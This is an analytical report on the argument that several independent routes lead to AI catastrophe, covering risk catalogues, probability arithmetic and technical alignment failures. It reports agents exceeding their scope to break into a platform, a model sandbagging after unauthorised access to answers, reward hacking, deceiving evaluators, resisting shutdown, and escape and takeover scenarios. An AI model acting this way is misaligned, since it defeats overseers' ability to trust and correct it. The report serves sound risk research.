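# The Argument That Many Independent Routes Lead to AI Catastrophe

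## The argument and its terms

The argument from many routes is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will probably lead to a catastrophe for humanity, because it could do so in several different ways, each sufficient by itself. It is a disjunctive argument, meaning one that infers that an outcome is likely because any one of several events would cause it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, described paths of the form "A or B or C could happen", any one of which could have bad consequences. Sotala was responding to a habit of discussing the danger through a single story, in which a research group builds a system that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics can fairly object that such a specific story depends on many details, each of which makes it less likely, so Sotala set out alternatives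 to it.

### Catastrophe and alignment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including a permanent loss of control over its own future. An AI catastrophe is an existential catastrophe in which AI is an essential cause. Lesser disasters count as large-scale harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential outcomes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay numerous and prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way of regaining it. Permanence is the hardest condition to establish. A disaster that killed billions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild and still steer their own future.

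Writers define AI catastrophe differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but exclude loss of political control to AI by itself. The official definition of a "loss of control" scenario, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so it includes losses that could be reversed. A probability given for one of these outcomes is therefore not an estimate of another.

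Roughly, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define alignment, an AI system is aligned with the people who design or use it if and only if it acts as they intend. Otherwise it is misaligned. An aligned system can still be dangerous, since the people it obeys may intend serious harm. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluation organisation METR called it a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's remark that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent then carried on because its task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same.

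Großmann also describes a wider usage, in which a system counts as misaligned whenever its behaviour turns out to be harmful. This usage would not work in the argument from many routes, because almost anything that could go wrong would count as misalignment, and all the routes would become one by definition. For example, an obedient system that helped its owner design a weapon would count as misaligned if the owner then used the weapon.

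### The four routes

A route is a type of causal path from advanced AI to catastrophe. Four of them carry most of the argument:

- The misalignment route: AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and take control or destroy humanity in doing so. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them even if nothing in its goal concerned people at all.
- The misuse route: people use AI that obeys them to cause a catastrophe or to seize permanent power.
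- The competition route: rivalry among many AI-equipped actors leads to a catastrophe that none of them wants. A state might, for example, start a war to stop an enemy from getting decisive AI first.
- The gradual erosion route: people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. No system has to rebel, and nobody has to plan the result.

Other authors group the risks differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five risks, four of which fit the list above if preventive war counts as a case of competition. The fifth is described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), where AI-driven disruptions accumulate and weaken institutions until a modest shock sets off a general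 collapse. That could belong under gradual erosion, or it could be a mixture of several routes. Using four categories is a convenience, and the argument should not depend on that number.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Each route has a substantial probability of leading to catastrophe.
2. Each route is sufficient: it would end in catastrophe even if every other route were closed.
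3. The routes are independent enough that closing or refuting one leaves the rest standing.
4. So the total risk, which is the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe, is high and hard to reduce.

In premise 2, a route is sufficient if its completion would cause the catastrophe without the help of any other route. A sufficient route need not be certain to occur.

Premise 3 makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is about closing a route, which means making sure that this kind of catastrophe cannot happen. The second is about refuting a route, which means showing that the catastrophe was never likely. The closest published statement of the whole argument is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive domain). They assert both claims. They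 say that a solution to the alignment problem, put into practice in every leading system, would by itself eliminate only the first of their five risks. They also say that the five risks rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

According to a footnote in the paper, all five risks presuppose that AI will become much more capable. The paper assumes this because advocates of racing assume it too. For readers who doubt it, the assumption needs its own defence, without which the case for all five risks weakens. The same footnote acknowledges that some of the risks may be anti-correlated. For example, learning that takeover by misaligned AGI is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more probable, presumably because AI that reliably obeys is more useful to someone with bad intentions.

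Critics of the argument dispute different premises. Those who find extinction through a rogue system or an engineered plague far-fetched deny premise 1. Nate Soares claims that ruin is disjunctive because humanity survives only if many separate things, from technical solutions to global coordination, all go right. People who challenge that claim also deny premise 1. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives 0.4% to 5% as examples of the median probability that various expert groups assign to human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, though it notes that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. These estimates cover all routes combined, so anyone who assigns 10% or more to a single route has to explain the gap. General evidence of danger doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, support for one step of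 a pathway does not automatically support the rest.

One reason to doubt premise 2 is that a single misaligned system might be unable to do anything irreversible in a world full of aligned ones. The same might be true of AI that obeys its users. Großmann argues that aligned systems can interact to produce severe societal harm, which gives the premise some support, but severe harm is much less than a permanent catastrophe. Another reason for doubt is hybrid scenarios, in which two or more routes each contribute a necessary part. If most realistic catastrophes were hybrids, few routes would be sufficient on their own, and closing any of the contributing routes would prevent the outcome.

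Premise 3 probably faces the most objections. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one category of risk can worsen another. For example, competitive pressure encourages companies to deploy systems in a hurry, which makes misalignment worse. Competitive pressure is then a shared driver, a factor that raises or lowers the probability of several routes together. A common-mode defeater, such as a lasting halt in AI progress, would block all the routes at once. Counting arguments does not show that the routes are independent, since AI Impacts warns that the items on its own list often do not point to independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence. Critics of premise 3 also complain that defenders of the argument move to another route whenever someone challenges the one under discussion. That move may be legitimate, but only if the new route has support of its own.

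People who accept all three premises can still dispute the step to the conclusion, because they may disagree about how the probabilities combine or about how much safer people would be if a single route were blocked.

### Four routes at 10% each

Suppose that each of the four routes has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. (The figure is an illustration and has no evidence behind it.) The chance of avoiding any particular route is then 0.9. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and the chance that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is

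0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

and the total risk is 1 − 0.6561 = 0.3439, or about 34%. For any number of independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the rule is

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Adding the four figures gives 40%, which is too high because it counts twice any case in which two routes would both have led to catastrophe. If the routes are not independent, the overall probability could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

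Much of the argument's appeal is that someone unconcerned by a 10% risk from each route may be startled by the 34% total. But if the risk from each route is 1%, the total is 3.9%, which is worth worrying about but is not the "high" total risk that the conclusion asserts. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1.

*AI Doom Is Not (Only) Disjunctive* points out that any event can be written as a disjunction or as a conjunction, so calling the risk disjunctive proves nothing by itself. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives as an example Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI, which has six conditions. Conjunctive models can yield high probabilities, although people tend to assume they yield low ones. For example, ten independent conditions that are each 99% likely will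 all hold about 90% of the time.

Cappelen and colleagues give the reverse of the running example, with four things that could save humanity: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a worldwide ban stops it, powerful systems turn out to have goals compatible with human survival, or people manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. A pessimist who gives each safeguard a 10% chance of working, supposing the earlier ones have failed, gets a 66% chance of destruction (0.9 to the fourth power, or 0.6561). This equals the chance of survival with four routes to catastrophe at 10% each. A moderate optimist who gives each safeguard 50% gets a 6.25% chance of destruction.

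### Overdetermination

An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, so that removing one of them does not prevent it. Bernstein's *Overdetermination Underdetermined* uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window and either rock alone would have shattered it. If somebody had caught Billy's rock, Suzy's would still have broken the window. Some people think AI catastrophe is overdetermined in the same way, and conclude that working to block a single route achieves nothing.

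Bernstein distinguishes overdetermination from preemption and joint causation. In preemption, one cause keeps the other from having its effect, as when Suzy's rock breaks the window before Billy's reaches it. In joint causation, each cause is necessary, as when neither rock is heavy enough to break the window without the other. Humanity can go extinct only once, so two routes to extinction would more likely be a case of preemption than of two sufficient causes taking effect together. The difference hardly matters to anyone trying to prevent extinction, because in both cases stopping one cause leaves another that is sufficient, so "overdetermined" can cover both. It does not cover joint causation, which is the structure of a hybrid scenario, because there stopping one cause is enough to prevent the outcome.

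A disjunctive argument can succeed without any overdetermination. If four independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 34%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 29%. So in roughly 85% of the cases that end in catastrophe, only one route led there, and closing it would have prevented the catastrophe. At 90% per route, nearly every catastrophe has more than one sufficient cause. The claim that closing one route is useless therefore requires far higher probabilities than the claim that the total risk is high.

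### Three disjunctions with one name

The alternatives in a disjunctive argument can be of different sorts. In the argument as stated, they are kinds of route to catastrophe: misalignment, misuse, competition, or gradual erosion.

It can also range over actors. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that each person who can use an AGI might try to dominate everyone else with it. Misuse is more probable with a thousand potential misusers than with one, which bears on premise 1. But it does not support premise 3, because all thousand are on the same route, and a safeguard that made catastrophic misuse impossible would stop them all.

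The argument can also cover successive systems, generations or years. The hazard is the probability of catastrophe from one system, generation or year, given that none has happened before. *AI Doom Is Not (Only) Disjunctive* puts the risk from the first AGI project at 5.25% and the overall risk at about 25%, on the grounds that humanity has to survive a long series of such projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that any of their five risks could arise long after the first AGI. The first such system might not be dangerously misaligned, but a more powerful successor might be. On this view, a route to catastrophe has to stay closed for later systems too.

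The same multiplication applies to all three, so they are easy to confuse. If 10% is the probability that misuse ever leads to catastrophe, it already includes every actor who might try and every year in which they might succeed. Multiplying again for each actor or year would count the same danger twice. In the running example, each 10% covers all actors and the whole future.

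## Lists of routes to AI catastrophe, from the first catalogues to 2026

Since 2015, researchers have published many catalogues of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and they disagree widely about how many there are. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives two broad paths, in which people turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Other authors list several dozen. Most of the difference comes from how they divide up the possible routes.

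How a list divides the routes can change the total risk. Suppose someone splits the misuse route in the running example into biological attacks and all other misuse. If the two parts share the original 10%, the total stays at about 34%. If each part gets 10%, the total rises to about 41%, although nobody has discovered a new danger.

For the argument from many routes, two catalogue entries should count as separate only if each describes a complete path to catastrophe and people could block either one without blocking the other. Many entries in the published catalogues fail this test, but misalignment and misuse pass it, since people can misuse obedient AI and stopping them would not correct a misaligned system's goals.

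### Catalogues by source of danger

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own changes to itself. This gives eight pathways. A programmer who sabotages a system before its release belongs under "on purpose, pre-deployment". The "on purpose, post-deployment" pathway would include a hacker who reverses one sign in the function that a working medical system maximises, so that it tries to multiply cancer cases instead of curing them.

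The eight pathways differ greatly in likelihood, and some of the cases they cover are not catastrophes. One pathway covers a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer's memory and turns a friendly system unfriendly, which Yampolskiy considers highly unlikely. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which took this taxonomy as its starting point, puts a person who writes fake political news with a language model under the same pathway as the hacker.

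Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems would fit several categories, and he put each where it seemed most likely to occur. The two stages are also hard to tell apart when a system keeps improving itself. The deliberate pathways overlap with all the others, because a malicious designer can build in any of the other flaws on purpose. Competition and gradual erosion have no category of their own, probably because Yampolskiy was asking how a particular system becomes dangerous, and those routes can lead to catastrophe without any single system becoming dangerous.

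Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, kept Yampolskiy's four sources and dropped the timing, which leaves four categories:

- malicious use, the intentional cause;
- an AI race, the environmental or structural cause;
- organizational risks, the accidental cause;
- rogue AIs, the internal cause.

"Environment" here means competitive pressure, where it previously meant cosmic rays and the like. The list's four categories also differ from the four routes in this report. The race category includes war between automated militaries and the slow displacement of people from the economy, so it covers the competition route and much of gradual erosion. Organizational risks, such as a leak from a careless company, mostly do not lead to catastrophe on their own, because a leaked system does no harm until somebody misuses it or it pursues a harmful goal of its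 own.

### Fault trees

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies fault trees, which engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. A fault tree has the disaster at the top, and each layer below contains the events or conditions that could produce the one above. Logic gates connect the layers. An OR gate means that any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, and an AND gate means that all of them are needed. If two lower events are independent and each has a 50% chance, the upper event has a 75% chance with an OR gate and a 25% chance with an AND gate.

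The disaster in their tree is a catastrophe caused by an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent. An AND gate joins six conditions:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this process.
2. People build a "seed" AI that can start it.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

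Containment means any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world completely. One part of containment is limiting takeoff, the AI's process of self-improvement. This can fail in six ways, because takeoff may be fast or slow and, at either speed, may come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. The other part is containing the finished superintelligence, which can fail in two ways, either because its developers never use any containment or because the superintelligence escapes.

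Barrett and Baum first join these two parts with "or" and then restate the condition with "and". The second version fits their definition better, since a superintelligence that is still contained has no decisive advantage. The "and" version gives 6 × 2 = 12 combinations that end in failed containment, compared with eight ways under "or". In both versions, they all lead to one condition, which produces a catastrophe only together with the other five. None is therefore a sufficient route, and a reliable method of giving the AI safe goals would block them all.

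Barrett and Baum wrote "AND/OR?" where they did not know which gate was right. One such gate concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI. If any one kind is enough for safety, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, but if safety needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities. If each kind had an independent 10% chance of failing, the same four possible failures would give a 0.01% chance of an unsafe AI in the first case and about 34% in the second.

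The tree also contains branches labelled "other", which make it formally complete but add no evidence. It covers only part of the subject, because Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of the analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. This report's definition of catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control.

### Several ways to take each step

To the objection that a takeover by AI would need a long chain of steps, Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of posts from 2016, replied that there are several ways to take each one. An AI could gain a decisive advantage in four ways:

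- Hardware overhang: somebody finds an algorithm that suddenly makes use of a great deal of idle computing power.
- Speed explosion: machines design ever faster machines.
- Intelligence explosion: AIs design ever smarter AIs.
- Gradual shift: businesses and governments hand over power as they automate.

A later post in the series, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), describes how an AI could become free to act. It might escape, or its owners might release it because they want to make money, think confinement is wrong, trust it, or are dying or losing a war and have little to lose. A confined AI could also end up making the decisions if people followed its advice routinely enough. Sotala cites Knight Capital, a trading company that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, as evidence that firms will accept large risks from automation.

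This is a good reply to the critics. A chain of three independent steps, each with a 50% chance, succeeds 12.5% of the time. If each step can happen in four independent ways, each with a 50% chance, the chain succeeds about 82% of the time. (Sotala's four ways to power are not independent, since an overhang could help set off either explosion.) But Sotala also describes each pathway as "sufficient by itself", when it is sufficient only for its own step. To cause a catastrophe, an AI needs power, freedom to act and a reason to turn on people, so blocking every way to any one of these would prevent it.

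Sotala's 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* added the question of when an AI would turn against humanity. It might do so long before it could be sure of winning. If two AIs are each preparing to take over, each risks losing to the other by waiting, so even one with slim chances might act. Because such an AI could be dangerous without a decisive strategic advantage, Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to society, defining a catastrophe as ten million or more deaths. An AI might gain this advantage through skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, without being generally superintelligent.

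The lower threshold adds scenarios to the list, but many of them are large-scale harms rather than existential catastrophes. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* gives an example in which several desperate AIs attack and do terrible damage before people contain them. Sotala suggests that such a disaster could disrupt institutions and make the next runaway project more destructive, which would make it a step on a longer route to existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe does not require a decisive advantage, though, because an AI could kill everybody and destroy itself in the same attack.

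### Power, agency and intent

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is responsible. Their table has eight levels of AI, from present-day systems to one that spans the galaxy, and ten kinds of agency, including human error, terrorism, misaligned AI and the interaction of many agents. They count several dozen scenarios, though most of the table's 80 cells are empty. They conclude that no single simple strategy can prevent all of these scenarios, and that the number of failure modes they found "suggests that there are more to come".

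That inference is weak, because the number depends on how finely Turchin and Denkenberger divide the scenarios. "Treacherous turn", "jailed AI" and "hidden AI" are separate rows in the table, but in their timeline they are successive stages of one scenario, in which an AI rebels, remains confined for a while, then escapes and hides on the internet. Preventing the rebellion would prevent all three. Turchin and Denkenberger also observe that real accidents usually combine errors at several levels, from lax regulation to an operator's mistake, though most have one main contributor. If AI catastrophes are similar, many of the entries are contributing causes that would not be enough on their own.

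Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, took a narrower subject, events that kill all or almost all humans, and classified them by who, if anyone, intended the killing. The five categories are unintentional events and those intended by a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. These categories are exhaustive, but they overlap unless each event is assigned to the first one it fits.

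The taxonomy counts an event as intentional if it involves an intention to kill some people. A war between automated armies is therefore an intentional killing by states, even if neither government wanted it to end in extinction. In this report's terms, such a war is a clear case of the competition route. Gradual erosion appears under unintentional killing, in a story where robots take over the economy and replace farmland with solar panels until people starve. The taxonomy leaves out falling birth rates and any future in which people survive but have no power. Its five categories cover every killing because a killing either involves an intention to kill or does not, but the taxonomy provides no evidence that any of them is probable.

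Risks can also be divided by outcome or speed. Sienicki and Sienicki classify them by outcome, so an engineered plague and a robot uprising belong to the same class if both end in extinction. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin finds the existing categories "fairly subjective" and prefers to describe each risk by seven properties, such as intent and whether it involves one agent or many. These properties allow 192 combinations, but Chin applies the properties to only six risks.

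### Arguments and entries in a database

The ten items that AI Impacts published in August 2024 are arguments rather than routes to catastrophe, so they overlap. One is that people will build capable agents with the wrong goals. Another compares AI to a second species that would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. A third rests on expert opinion and describes no route.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again. Estimates rose by 1.3 percentage points on average. About 65% of participants kept their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The most effective arguments were about people using new power for ends that others would find catastrophic,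 wider access to dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for human control, while the argument from expert opinion was the least effective.

The pollsters also included a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom for raising people's estimates but third from the top for how compelling they found it, so the ratings are weak evidence of an argument's quality. Because each person read only one argument, the pollsters could not test whether a longer list is more persuasive.

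The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It holds more than 1,600 risks in 24 subdomains, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). The 2026 version draws on 74 earlier frameworks, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that the repository lists equivalent concepts from different frameworks separately. The number of entries therefore partly reflects how often people have written about the same risk.

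In June 2026, MIT researchers published a study in which 272 experts and practitioners from 37 countries assessed the 24 categories. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that 18 of them received at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. Eighteen independent routes at 10% each would give a total risk of about 85%. But the repository covers subjects such as privacy, discrimination and misinformation, few of which are complete paths to an existential catastrophe.

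Another catalogue from 2026, *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, comes from a project led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. For each scenario on a tree, it gives the probability that the scenario happens and the probability of doom if it does. It describes the scenarios as independent, and also as mutually exclusive within each level. Two events that are each possible on their own cannot be both, because if one mutually exclusive event occurs, the other becomes impossible. Making the scenarios mutually exclusive is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it does not show that the dangers are independent.

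### One story in three catalogues

Suppose a company fears falling behind a competitor, so it skips some tests and releases a flawed system. The system will help anyone design a deadly virus if they word the request the right way. A criminal discovers the wording and releases a virus that kills nearly everybody.

In Yampolskiy's taxonomy, the flaw is a mistake made before deployment, and the criminal's instructions are a deliberate act after it. The story therefore fits two of the eight pathways, neither of which includes the race between the companies. It fits three of the four categories used by Hendrycks and colleagues: the race, the company's poor safety practices, and malicious use. They describe a very similar chain, in which a race leads a company to save money on security, its system leaks, and someone with bad intentions obtains it.

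Critch and Tsimerman classify this case by what the criminal intended, regardless of how the company behaved. If the criminal meant to kill even a few people, it is an intentional killing by an individual. If the criminal believed the virus was harmless and meant only to frighten people, it is unintentional.

So the same deaths could appear once, twice or three times, depending on the catalogue. They still result from one causal chain, and breaking it at any point would have saved everyone. The scenario is a hybrid if the race was a necessary part of that chain.

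One way to avoid such multiple entries is to separate direct sources of existential risk from factors that make other risks worse, as the forum post *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* does. The race would then be a factor and the virus a source. But the author admits that the boundary is fuzzy. War, for instance, appears as a source if it ends civilization and as a factor if it only destroys the trust that countries need to deal with other dangers.

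### What a catalogue establishes

A long list is poor evidence that there are many independent routes, because it can grow when its compiler splits one route into several, repeats entries or counts a mere step as a route. But it does show that the case for danger does not rest on one scenario. For example, someone who shows that an intelligence explosion is impossible has not answered the worry that people will gradually hand over power to AI. Anyone who proposes a single safeguard must also explain how it would deal with each entry on the list.

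When the aim is to find a defence against every pathway, overlap between the entries is harmless and may even help. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) points out that overlapping categories provide redundancy for this purpose. Someone estimating the total risk has to remove the overlaps, and then needs separate evidence that each remaining route is probable and sufficient to cause catastrophe.

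## The many ways technical alignment can fail

People who think misalignment is the most likely route to catastrophe often defend that view with a second disjunctive argument, that any of several technical failures could leave a powerful AI system with harmful goals. These failures all belong to one route, so adding more of them to the list should raise an estimate of the total risk only if it makes misalignment more likely.

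### Yudkowsky's 43 items

The best-known list is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published an edited version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. The original has 43 numbered items, which fall into seven groups:

| Items | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Why people cannot avoid the problem | If one developer holds back, others will build AGI later |
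| 10–15 | The jump from safe training to dangerous use | Some problems first appear when a system is already able to kill people |
| 16–22 | Giving a system the intended goal | Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they use contraception |
| 23–24 | Keeping a system open to correction | A system cannot achieve its goal after somebody switches it off |
| 25–33 | Checking a system's thoughts and plans | Training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that it misses |
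| 34–36 | Confining AIs or setting them against each other | The AIs might cooperate and leave people out |
| 37–43 | The state of the research field | Nobody has a plan |

Only the 24 items from 10 to 33 describe ways alignment itself can fail. The rest are about why failure would be fatal or why the field is unlikely to prevent it.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that could carry out some enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks every problem on the list has a solution, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claims that people are not on course to find the solutions in time, or to get them right on the first attempt that matters.

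According to MIRI's version, two items are each enough to defeat many "naive" proposals. Item 10 is that developers cannot teach alignment by letting a lethally dangerous system act and then penalising the results. Item 16 is that training a system on an exact target does not produce a system that pursues that target. The claim that each item defeats many proposals is much weaker than premise 2, which requires a route to end in catastrophe by itself. A proposal can survive item 16 if it never assumed that training on a target would produce a system that pursues it.

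### What has to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, listed 16 things that need to go right, under three headings. Some concern the state of the world. For example, there must be a way to use early AGI that prevents the world's destruction, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out. Others concern research. People must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. The largest group concerns the organisation that builds AGI, which must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep the technology from leaking.

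Soares put the chance that misalignment alone leads to ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He left out misuse because he was fairly optimistic about it if people solved all the other problems, so his pessimism does not depend on there being several routes to catastrophe.

"Many things must go right" and "many things can go wrong" are logically the same claim, by De Morgan's law. If survival requires all of the conditions G₁ to Gₙ, then ruin follows if any of them fails. This is true whether or not the conditions are independent, but the probability that they all hold depends on how they are correlated. Sixteen independent conditions that are each 87% likely will all hold only about 11% of the time. Soares concedes that his conditions are correlated, which makes survival more likely than multiplying their probabilities suggests.

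The rule also requires every condition to be necessary, and Soares admits that some of his can replace one another. For example, a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. In that case, ruin would require both the technical solution and the team to fail. His list also assumes that a misaligned system would defeat humanity.

### Five failures and how they are connected

Developers shape much of a modern AI system's behaviour through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to repeat whatever scored well. The grader can be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests.

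Training may reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose developers want a model that writes correct programs. They cannot measure correctness directly, so they reward any program that passes certain tests. A program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers will also pass, so training makes such cheating more common. Human graders also make systematic errors, and some answers score well by exploiting them. Better learning would not fix this, because a model that learned the flawed reward perfectly and applied it everywhere would also cheat everywhere.

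A model can learn the wrong goal from a correct signal, because different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Running to the right had always led to the coin, so the agent learned to run right. A more accurate grader would not have helped, because every reward was already correct.

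Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to new situations. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests in a chat window without learning anything that restrains it when it is running a company's computers. In MIRI's version of the argument, this failure is unavoidable in the case that matters most, because developers have to train a system where its mistakes are survivable and then rely on it where they are not. Training it against takeover in a toy setting would, on this view, produce only a few narrow fixes that later fail. This problem overlaps with that of a wrong goal, since the coin agent also seemed fine until its surroundings changed, and a system with exactly the right goal would probably keep it in new situations. But a system might have no stable goal, only separate habits for separate settings.

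A model deceives its evaluators when it behaves well, or hides what it did, because somebody may be checking. Højmark and colleagues cite a case, documented by Anthropic, in which the Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model can also distort a test without lying. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Solving the problems of signal, goal and carry-over would mostly solve deception too, since a model with good aims in every situation has little to hide. Solving only deception would reveal bad aims but not remove them.

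Finally, a system may resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and keeps that goal, so even a slightly wrong goal gives the system a reason to prevent shutdown or retraining. MIRI's researchers tried to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself, and MIRI reports that they failed. Resistance would be much less dangerous in a system with good aims. If a system always accepted correction, people could fix any mistakes they noticed in its aims.

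These five failures are therefore not five sufficient causes. A wrong signal, a wrong goal or poor carry-over can give a system harmful aims, and deception or resistance can stop people from repairing them. In a fault tree, this would be two OR gates joined by an AND gate. Suppose that each failure has an independent 10% chance. If any one of the five were enough for disaster, the chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With the two gates it is

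(1 − 0.9³) × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.271 × 0.19 = 0.051,

or about 5%.

Yudkowsky would not accept the assumption of independence. A capable system with harmful aims has a strong motive to hide them and resist repair, so deception or resistance might be almost certain once the aims are bad. The chance of disaster would then be close to 27%. He also expects that if one developer detects the problem and stops, another will go ahead. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often people would catch a misaligned system in time and hold back, and listing more ways a system could acquire bad aims does not settle it.

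### Reward-seeking

Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether these failures have separate causes. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, a model's tendency to base its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it acts exactly like a model whose goal is to do what they intend.

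The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it, each on a different set of documents, using thousands of invented news articles, internal memos and the like. In one set the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though it did less well with the model trained to please users.

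They then took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and made 36 copies of each with different beliefs. On 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16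 to 78 percentage points during training.

The evidence for a general trend is weaker than these numbers suggest. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the amount or kind of RL a developer uses.

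Where reward-seeking does occur, this one disposition can produce most of the failures described above. A reward-seeker exploits the grader's mistakes, and it has the wrong goal even if the grader makes none. Without a grader, nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers intended. It can pass alignment tests because those tests are graded too, and in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the grading. Fixing reward-seeking would help with all of these failures.

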